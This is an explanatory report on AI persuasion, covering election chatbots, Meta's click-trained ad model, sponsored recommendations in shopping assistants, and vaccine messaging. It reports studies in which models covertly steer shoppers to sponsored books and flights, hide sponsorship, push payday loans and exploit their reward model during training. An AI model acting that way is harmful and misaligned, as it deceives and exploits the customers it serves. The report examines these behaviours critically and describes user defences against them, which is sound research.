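In 2024, expert testers judged about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). One model incorrectly answered that Californians could vote by text message. The two studies used different questions and standards, so comparing them can't show exactly how much chatbots have improved.

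A chatbot can also leave voters better informed. Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party affiliation to discuss their priorities with a chatbot designed to explain where the parties stand. They found large effects on knowledge across three experiments, according to Macdonald (2026). Unlike most political persuasion experiments, these measured whether people's factual beliefs became more accurate.

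### The rules for campaigns and AI companies

US rules on campaigns' use of AI differ for phone calls, texts and advertisements. In February 2024, after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on automated calls. A campaign generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI-generated voice. The ruling did not cover text written by a language model.

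The clearest rules for campaign texts come from the states. North Dakota and California require a campaign to say in its first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR. Early disclosure matters because a voter who finds out only after a long exchange has already been misled about who was writing. New Jersey was considering a requirement to disclose when generative AI is used to provide election information.

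No federal rule requires a label on AI-generated political advertisements, and many states don't require one either. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame these uneven rules for the number of advertisements with no disclosure. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a new rule on AI. It said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

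The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, requires labels that identify who paid for an ad and restricts the use of personal data to target people. It doesn't apply to US elections, but it addresses a kind of deception that AI labels don't. If a tram company advertised before a town's vote, residents couldn't learn from a "made with AI" label who had paid for the ad.

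AI companies also limited political uses of their models. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a broader ban in September 2025 but still prohibited deceptive political content and voter targeting. These policies apply only to the companies' own models, so a campaign can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers.

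## Meta's ad-writing model trained on clicks

Political campaigns rarely learn whether an advertisement won them any votes, but businesses that advertise on Facebook can see how many people clicked. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used such clicks to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisements, and tested it in a field experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers. They believe this is the largest study so far of generative AI in ordinary use. All the researchers were current or former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and sells its advertising space.

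AdLlama worked inside Text Generation, a feature of the software businesses use to set up Facebook advertisements. The advertiser types a text and the model suggests other versions. In the researchers' example, a bookshop starts with "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The bookshop can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

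### How the model learned what people click on

Meta launched the feature in November 2023 using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, a small model by today's standards. It had been trained only to imitate examples, which a larger model produced by rewriting existing advertisements under instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Both versions could copy the style of a good advertisement, but their training included no information about which texts people clicked on.

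AdLlama started from the second imitation model and went through further training:

1. Many advertisers had already tested several handwritten texts for the same advertisement. The researchers collected cases in which the image, title and targeting were identical and only the main text differed. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
2. They put the texts in pairs and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of views, so 60 clicks from 2,000 views is 3%. This produced about 7 million pairs.
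3. They trained a reward model to give the winner in each pair a higher score than the loser.
4. The imitation model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring texts more likely. This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

Unlike in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, the scores changed the model that wrote the texts.

The third step uses a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

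$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The prompt is *x*, the two competing texts are *y₁* and *y₂*, and *r* is the score the reward model gives each text. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance. If the first text scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the actual winners as high a probability as possible.

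The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably partly because clicks are a noisy measure. Suppose one of the bookshop's texts has a true click-through rate of 3.0% and another has 3.2%. If each gets 2,000 views, the worse text will come out ahead more than a third of the time by chance. Many of the 7 million pairs may therefore be labelled with the wrong winner. Meta's delivery system also influences who sees each version, so a text can win because it reached a more interested audience.

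Earlier ad-writing systems had also been trained on clicks. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of automated ad writing, describes several that used reinforcement learning to do this. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues trained a model to turn weaker advertisements into stronger ones, using only pairs whose click-through rates differed by more than 10%. This threshold excludes some of the pairs with the most similar rates, where chance has the most influence on which ad does better.

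The fourth step maximises this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y) \Big]$$

- π is the model in training, *y* is a text it writes, and 𝔼 means the average over many advertisements and texts.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the text.
- The KL term is a penalty for drift. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next words have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that training started from.
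- The length term counts the words and word fragments in the text. The researchers added it because the model tended to write texts that were too long.
- β and α set how heavily the two penalties count.

Suppose one draft for the bookshop scores 1.5 and loses 0.3 for drift and 0.2 for length, which leaves 1.0. A second draft, full of capital letters, scores 1.8 but loses 0.9 for drift and 0.3 for length, which leaves 0.6, so training favours the first. The total doesn't depend on whether a draft is true, so a false promise of free coffee would raise it if the reward model predicted that the promise would attract clicks.

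The penalties did not fully stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore chose a version from before the texts got worse, using a second reward model and a small number of human judgments. They report no check for slight exaggeration, which people notice much less easily than repetition.

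### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted only ads meant to prompt an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase, and only views in Facebook's mobile feed.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
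| Advertisers | 17,632 | 17,217 |
| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

The adjusted click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Allowing for the margin of error, the increase is between about 0.7% and 13%, so the evidence that AdLlama got more clicks is much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure. The unadjusted increase is about 13%, but the researchers sensibly treat the adjusted figure as their main result because it accounts for each advertiser's past performance.

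If the bookshop's advertisement got one million views and the imitation model's texts had a click-through rate of 3%, they would bring 30,000 clicks. AdLlama's texts would bring 6.7% more, or 32,010. The extra 2,010 clicks would raise the click-through rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or one click for every 500 views. Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from about 200 to 4,000 clicks. This is a tiny change in each reader's behavior, but it could be worth a lot to a company that shows advertisements to billions of people.

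Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more advertisements. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers preferred its suggestions, which seems likely. The extra variations also complicate the main result. They gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which may have produced some of the extra clicks even if the average text was no better.

On the other hand, the 6.7% may understate the gain from AdLlama's own texts. It covers every eligible advertisement that an advertiser created, including those for which they ignored the model's suggestions. This dilutes the effect, as in the basic-income experiment. Only about 26% of the advertisers had made an advertisement with the tool in the months before the test.

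The test compared two language models, so it can't show that AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a target that would answer this question. It measures success by how much higher the click-through rate is for the model's text than for the text a merchant or the advertising platform had already written for the same item.

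### What a click can and can't show

Clicks are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers about how persuasive an advertisement seems, because they record what people do. But the click-through rate also counts people who clicked by accident or already wanted the product, and it misses people who remember the advertisement and later buy the product in a shop without ever clicking.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases are the real goal. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that measuring them would have been much noisier. But they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which doesn't follow unless the extra clicks lead to sales. The next table continues the bookshop example, with invented figures for how many people buy something after clicking.

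| | Clicks | Clickers who buy | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 30,000 | 2.0% | 600 |
| AdLlama, if its clickers are just as keen | 32,010 | 2.0% | 640 |
| AdLlama, if its clickers are slightly less keen | 32,010 | 1.8% | 576 |

In the last row, the bookshop gets more clicks but sells fewer books. This could easily happen if the new text attracts curious people who leave when they see the price. Suppose one version of the advertisement says that a reading costs £20 and another leaves the price out. The second will probably get more clicks, and a reward model trained on the pair would learn to give higher scores to texts that don't mention the price. Training on clicks can therefore reward advertisements that are true but leave out relevant facts, even if nobody at Meta or the bookshop wants to mislead anyone.

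It is unknown whether this happened with AdLlama. The experiment measured clicks, but the researchers did not report how many of the 640,000 ad variations contained false or misleading claims. They also did not ask readers what they believed, whether they felt misled, or whether they regretted a purchase. A hidden sponsor or aim is less of a worry here than in the political experiments, because an advertisement at least shows who is advertising and that they want to sell something. The main risks are false claims and true claims that leave out important facts.

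The researchers give one hint that false claims were a problem. They mention that the larger model's rewrites contained more hallucinations than the human ones. They used those rewrites to train both imitation models, and AdLlama inherited that training. Anyone with access to the data could check by comparing each suggestion with the advertiser's original text and counting the claims that the original doesn't support.

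The advertiser had to approve each suggestion before it ran. This is a safeguard against false claims, since a bookshop owner, for example, knows whether the shop serves free coffee. It protects readers less when the advertiser likes the exaggeration.

### Advertisements fitted to personality

Psychologists have also tried to improve AI-written advertising by matching the text to the reader's personality. Experiments by Matz and colleagues in 2024 and by Meguellati and colleagues had mixed results.

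These researchers began with a theory of why an advertisement should appeal to a certain kind of person. AdLlama needed no such theory or personality profile for its training, because it learned from what had attracted clicks before. No experiment has compared the two methods directly, so it isn't clear which is the better guide. The personality experiments mostly measured what people said about a message or a purchase, while AdLlama's test measured clicks. The methods can also be combined. In June 2025, Meta announced tools that write in a brand's own tone, translate its texts and offer "text personas", according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising.

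### Automated advertising since the test

Meta's tools have moved closer to a continuous cycle of writing and testing advertisements. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on old data, and suggested feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into the training. In June 2026, Meta began offering selected advertisers a tool that identifies which of their advertisements are working, generates new ones on that basis and tests them, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). The tool repeats this cycle for each advertiser, whether or not the results also retrain the underlying model. By October, marketers could also make versions of a video with different lengths, captions or final scenes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

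Other developers have tried to find a better reward than clicks. *RELATE* (2026) trains an ad-writing model on a reward that combines the quality and variety of the texts with the conversion rate, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up. This reward is closer to what an advertiser wants and would discourage texts that attract only idle curiosity, but a false claim that sells the product could still earn a high reward.

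Meta said in 2025 that its Advantage+ sales campaigns raised the return on advertising spending by 22%, as PPC Land reports. These campaigns automate much more than the wording, so the figure is weak evidence of how well AI-written text works. The same is true of Meta's revenue, which was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). The growth in advertising revenue came more from higher prices than from extra advertisements, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*.

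Human approval has become a weaker safeguard. Rijo reports that Meta's AI added an illustration to an advertisement for Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, without the company's knowledge. An account update had switched the feature on. The advertising agency Exverus found that Meta's tools had translated texts and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the tools. The outdoor retailer REI faced a backlash over an AI-altered picture that showed a bicycle with two handlebars, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*.

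The bicycle was probably a mistake, but it would be a deception if a company knowingly kept an altered picture because it flattered the product.

Meta considers checking the results the advertiser's job. In its earlier terms, it warned that the output of its AI tools might be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading", and made advertisers who chose to use the tools responsible for that output. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that new terms, planned for autumn 2026, would have made advertisers "solely responsible" even for changes made by features that Meta itself had switched on. Meta postponed the new terms indefinitely in early November, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

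Meta labels advertising images that AI has created or significantly edited, but readers wouldn't learn from those labels that a model had written an ad's text. A label would also do little to show whether the text was true.

In November 2023, Meta barred advertisers from using its generative tools for advertisements about politics, health, financial services, housing, jobs or credit, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yet the AdLlama test a few months later included 1,494 healthcare, pharmaceutical and biotech advertisers, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain how the ban applied to them. They also suggest using their training method for vaccination campaigns, where a misleading text could do far more harm than a misleading advertisement for a bookshop.

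Advertisers may not learn why a text worked. The agency Brainlabs warns that Meta's AI can improve a campaign's results while knowledge of what worked stays within Meta, according to Rijo (2026), in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*. If a new version of an ad sells more books because it leaves out the price of the reading, the bookshop may see only that sales went up.

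## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

People know that a Facebook advertisement is paid for, but they expect advice when they ask a chatbot which laptop to buy. Chatbots and AI search tools now carry advertising too. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), Sam Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, but OpenAI later projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

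OpenAI began its US test of advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, with logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. The advertisements appear below the answer, visually separate and labelled as sponsored. According to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails*, OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with advertisements. People on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer free messages a day.

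OpenAI originally promised to keep advertisements in ChatGPT away from sensitive or regulated topics. By August 2026 it allowed some health and finance advertisements, and it had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that in October OpenAI described how a language model infers what a user wants over several messages before an auction decides which advertisement to show. That month OpenAI was also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT prepares its reply, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

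OpenAI's promise depends on keeping advertisements separate from answers. Putting advertisements in the answers would reduce their quality only slightly. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising inside chatbot replies, found that models instructed to do this scored about 2% lower on certain benchmarks.

### An experiment with sponsored books

To find out what would happen if the assistant itself did the selling, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Salvi and Horta Ribeiro had also worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment. The chat versions worked as follows:

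1. The participant told the assistant what they wanted to read. The assistant ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2.
2. The software found the five closest matches and randomly marked one of them as sponsored.
3. The assistant displayed all five, and the participant either picked one or asked for more.
4. The participant said whether they had noticed any bias, and chose between keeping the book and taking $1 instead.
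5. The researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let the participant make the second choice again.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the others. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The five groups differed in how the sponsored books appeared. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no label. The second group's assistant put the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's own descriptions. The third group's assistant had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship. The fourth group's assistant pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. The fifth group's assistant had to hide the sponsorship and avoid raising suspicion, for example by writing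 descriptions of similar length.

| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Change after the truth came out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
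| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

People picked sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive assistant as with the search page. Comparing it with the assistant that only placed the sponsored book first is more informative, because the two conversations were otherwise alike. The persuasive assistant's rate was 34 percentage points higher, so about one person in three picked a sponsored book because of how the assistant described the choices. Chatting instead of searching made no detectable difference by itself.

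The effect is much larger than those in most of the political experiments. This makes sense because people who ask for a novel usually have no strong view about which of five unfamiliar titles is best, and a wrong choice does them little harm. The assistant can also promote a product right away because the person has just asked for a recommendation, whereas the covert chatbot that argued about basic income had to wait for a chance to bring it up.

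### Labels and detection

The label and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure is far from sufficient, and the 55.5% rate supports them. Labels may still have had some effect, because the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the labelled and unlabelled versions. They ran the labelled version in February, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, but used the same recruitment site, so the participants probably differed little.

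Only 40% of the people who were shown labels said they had noticed bias. The low figure may not reflect inattention, because the survey question was whether the recommendations seemed biased, not whether any books were sponsored. A reader could see the label, decide that the book suited them anyway, and truthfully answer no.

The figures for the unlabelled groups are easier to interpret. About 11% of people reported bias even when the assistant only placed the sponsored book first. Many of these reports were probably false alarms, since most of the books people named were not sponsored. The share was only slightly higher in the covert group, at 14.6%, even though the assistant had raised sales of sponsored books by 14 percentage points over placement alone. But the covert assistant persuaded far fewer people than the one that openly pushed sponsored books.

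### Whether people regretted their choice

People in the persuasion groups kept their book about as often as those in the other groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant had convinced people and not just pressured them into clicking. But the rate covers everyone in each group, including those who picked an unsponsored book, so regret among the persuaded would lower it only slightly. In every group, most people preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that few felt strongly about their choice.

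A shopper's conviction that they want a product also doesn't show that the assistant's advice was honest. A reader may sincerely want to keep a dull thriller because the assistant called it a masterpiece.

After learning the truth, 26 of the 152 people in the unlabelled persuasion group who had kept their book switched to the money, and 5 people switched from the money to the book. The drop in people keeping their book was just as large among those who had seen labels. They already knew which books had sponsors, so they may have been reacting to learning that the assistant had tried to steer them. Most people in every group stuck to their decision.

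### Talking down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the assistants described the books. They defined eleven tactics and had three language models check every description for them, counting a tactic only if all three found it. For each conversation, they compared how often the assistant used a tactic on sponsored books and on the other books.

| Tactic | Difference with persuasion (points) | Difference with covert persuasion (points) |
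|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | +65 | +33 |
| Unverifiable claims about its reception | +43 | not given |
| Claims that the catalogue shows to be false | +3 | not given |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 | −38 |
| Flat descriptions that give no reason to read it | −42 | −8 |

A minus sign means that the tactic was more common for unsponsored books. The assistant also used superlatives and emotional language almost always for sponsored books and rarely for the others, a difference of 96 points. It wrote 67 more words about the sponsored books.

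Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a novel about the Second World War. The assistant calls the sponsored novel unforgettable and says it is perfect for someone who loved the last book the shopper mentioned. It describes another as "well written, though some may find it slow" and a third as "a story set in wartime France". Each statement might be true, but only the description of the sponsored novel gives the shopper a reason to want it.

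Making the unsponsored books sound less appealing predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. If an assistant attached caveats to all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it had treated them equally. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for linking the book to the reader's tastes. Praise had no detectable association with choice, but nearly every sponsored book received it, so there was too little variation to measure its effect well.

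These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but the assistant chose its own tactics in each conversation. Sometimes the sponsored book will happen to be the only one of the five that fits the request. An honest assistant would then add caveats to the other four, and the reader would choose the sponsored book because it fit. Caveats would therefore be correlated with choosing the sponsored book even if they persuaded nobody. The association also weakened when the researchers controlled for features such as the length of the descriptions, and no single tactic's association was then statistically significant. To test whether caveats affect readers' choices, the researchers would have to randomly assign readers to assistants told either to add caveats or to leave them out.

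### What kind of deception this was

The unlabelled assistants had a hidden sponsor, and their written instructions show that the researchers intended to hide it. The flat descriptions and selective caveats look like selective truth. False claims were rare among those that could be checked against the catalogue. The other claims are harder to classify. "Critics adored it", for example, may reflect real reviews in the model's training data, or it may have no basis. Nobody checked these claims against outside sources or asked participants what they believed about the books.

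The experiment shows what an assistant can do when told to sell, which differs from what commercial chatbots do now. The models were told that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more willing to take part. ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the group in which the sponsored book came first with a neutral description, though ChatGPT labels its advertisements and keeps them out of the answer. A real advertiser would probably promote books that suited the reader instead of random ones, which could persuade more people.

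### Models that put the sponsor first without a hard push

A company might only mention to its assistant that it has sponsors and would like them favoured, rather than order it to persuade anyone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to such a suggestion. The models played a booking assistant with two flights to offer, one from a sponsoring airline at nearly twice the price of the other. No real customers took part, so the study shows what the models wrote but not whether anyone would have bought the more expensive ticket.

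Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested that they were well off, compared with 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues used a formula to separate concern for the customer from concern for the company:

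$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

- σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, as in the formula for AdLlama's reward model.
- α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight.
- *c_n* and *c_s* are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, and *w* is the customer's wealth.
- *r* is the commission rate, so *r c_s* is what the company earns from the sponsor.
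- β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the customer's loss and to the company's gain.

If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, the middle fraction is −1.5 for a customer with $500 and about −0.004 for one with $200,000. A model with a high β would therefore steer the poorer customer away from the expensive flight much more strongly than the richer one.

Most models had a high α and responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-3.5. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to around 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few percentage points. A model trying to earn money for the company should respond more strongly to the commission. The models seem instead to do what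 their instructions suggest unless the customer obviously can't afford the product.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with a non-sponsoring airline. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight as better than the one the customer wanted, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

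Here the models left out the sponsorship without having been told to persuade at all costs. This doesn't show that they meant to mislead anyone, because a model may simply not repeat its private instructions to a customer. As with the campaign that keeps using an inaccurate chatbot, the intention would be clearer if the company knew about the omissions.

The rates of concealment are also uncertain because they depend on another language model's classification of what counts as disclosure. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from their tests. Two models flagged concealment in about a third of the replies, and the other flagged it in 5%.

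The worst results involved payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high costs. Wu and colleagues had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice, and told the models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. It is hard to see how such a loan would benefit someone in that position, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the lenders. The other nine models in this test suggested them in at least 60% of replies.

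### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments in May 2026 with twelve models. Ten were open models that Wu and colleagues had not tested, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. With two other models as judges, the average was 65% and 71%. The replication still supports the main finding that many models favour a sponsor after a mild suggestion.

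It also supports the finding about loans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 of their replies, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs. These figures come from a keyword search, which would also count warnings against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

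They then tested what customers could do to protect themselves by adding a short request to the message.

| Added request | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
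| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request, which asked for a table and told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight, almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, whichever model acted as judge. The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role, because the instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without a table, and nobody tested a table alone.

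The advice is useful for flights, where a customer can name a rule that settles the choice, such as the cheapest acceptable ticket. It would help less with novels, because someone who wants a story about the Second World War has no such rule. Asking for the main strengths and weaknesses of every book might counter flat descriptions, but an assistant firmly instructed to sell could slant those too. The customer also has to suspect that something is wrong, and most people in the book experiment did not. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that someone desperate for money cannot shop around.

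### What the advertising rules require

US law already covers much of the deception possible when shopping assistants promote sponsored products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, including advertising, and Wu and colleagues describe how the Commission has applied it. In 2020 the Commission brought a complaint against LendEDU, a financial comparison site, over rankings that looked objective but depended on payments from the companies listed. It has also warned that hiding important information, such as mandatory fees, can be deceptive. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead, so a practice can be legally deceptive without meeting the usual philosophical definition, which requires intent.

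A shop that used the unlabelled book assistant would probably break these rules by presenting paid promotion as impartial advice. The shop also could not easily blame the model. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

European rules are similar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid placement, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to make advertisements recognisable. Both were written for listings and separate advertisements, where a label can mark exactly what someone has paid for.

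The labelled book assistant disclosed which books had sponsors, but readers couldn't tell from a label on one book that the assistant had deliberately described the other four without enthusiasm. Regulators would struggle with this because a lukewarm description is neither a false claim nor a hidden fee, and they would have to decide how much praise an unsponsored novel deserves.

Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, limiting the tactics that shopping assistants may use, and having independent auditors inspect their instructions. Auditors would have caught the book assistant immediately because its instructions were in writing. They could miss an assistant that had learned to favour sponsors through training on sales, because it might have no written instruction to do so.

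## Vaccine messages and health chatbots

A health body that promotes vaccination usually wants what is best for the patient, while a shop can profit when its assistant steers a customer to a worse book. Persuasion by health bodies therefore arouses less suspicion, but it can still leave people with false beliefs. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared GPT-3's appeals for Covid-19 vaccination with posts by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, which was also handicapped by training data that ended in 2019 and contained nothing about Covid-19.

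### Choosing GPT-3's best messages

The researchers prompted GPT-3 in three ways and checked the messages it produced. They counted a message as usable if, without editing, it was accurate and relevant and promoted vaccination or another healthy behaviour.

| Prompt | Messages | Accurate | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 30 | 73% | 13% |
| Instruction with two sample messages | 52 | 58% | 31% |
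| Short instruction to a version of GPT-3 built to follow instructions | 10 | 40% | 20% |

Only 22 of the 92 messages GPT-3 generated were usable. In one of the others, it wrote that US regulators had approved a nasal spray called the "CAIV-19 vaccine", which did not exist. It had probably adapted information about nasal flu vaccines from its training data.

The researchers picked ten usable messages to represent GPT-3's best work and compared them with ten CDC posts. Each of 852 people rated one message without knowing who had written it. GPT-3's messages scored slightly higher. On a five-point scale for strength of argument, unvaccinated people gave GPT-3's messages an average of 3.05 and the CDC's 2.76, while vaccinated people gave them 4.17 and 4.07. Unvaccinated people who had read a GPT-3 message also rated vaccination 0.9 points more favorably on a nine-point scale.

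This result comes from GPT-3 working with a human editor, who rejected most of its output. With only ten messages on each side, one or two unusually good ones could also explain much of the difference.

The ratings provide even less evidence about whether the messages would get anyone vaccinated. About two-thirds of the participants had already received the vaccine. The others gave their opinions right after reading a short text, and the researchers did not check who later got vaccinated.

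### Labels that name an AI as the author

In another experiment, Karinshak and colleagues showed 1,496 people the same messages with different labels. The labels credited the messages to the CDC, doctors or AI, and some messages had no label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so many were false. The table gives the average rating for strength of argument.

| Label | GPT-3's messages | CDC's messages |
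|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 3.60 |
| CDC | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Doctors | 3.79 | 3.70 |
| AI | 3.60 | 3.63 |

The AI label lowered ratings of GPT-3's messages by a third of a point, which eliminated their lead over the CDC's unlabelled messages. It barely changed ratings of the CDC's messages. Attitudes towards vaccination did not differ clearly between the labels. The researchers excluded 120 people who couldn't name the source they had seen. Many people scrolling through social media would also overlook the label, so its effect in practice could be smaller.

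Participants trusted AI less than the CDC or doctors. When the researchers adjusted for trust, the AI-labelled messages scored highest, and they concluded that distrust explains the lower ratings before adjustment. That is plausible, but the adjustment is hard to interpret because it in effect compares people with unusually high trust in AI to people with unusually low trust in doctors.

Experiments in other fields also suggest that labels affect ratings more reliably than they affect persuasion. Karinshak and colleagues describe earlier work in which people found professional meteorologists more credible than AI reporters. In politics, AI disclaimers made voters trust campaign videos less, but Claude was no less persuasive when it said it was an AI.

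The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion. These warnings drew on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people become more resistant once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. People can't tell from a label that only names the author whether the text is meant to persuade them. A parent who reads "written by AI" still doesn't know whether the chatbot was instructed to promote a vaccine.

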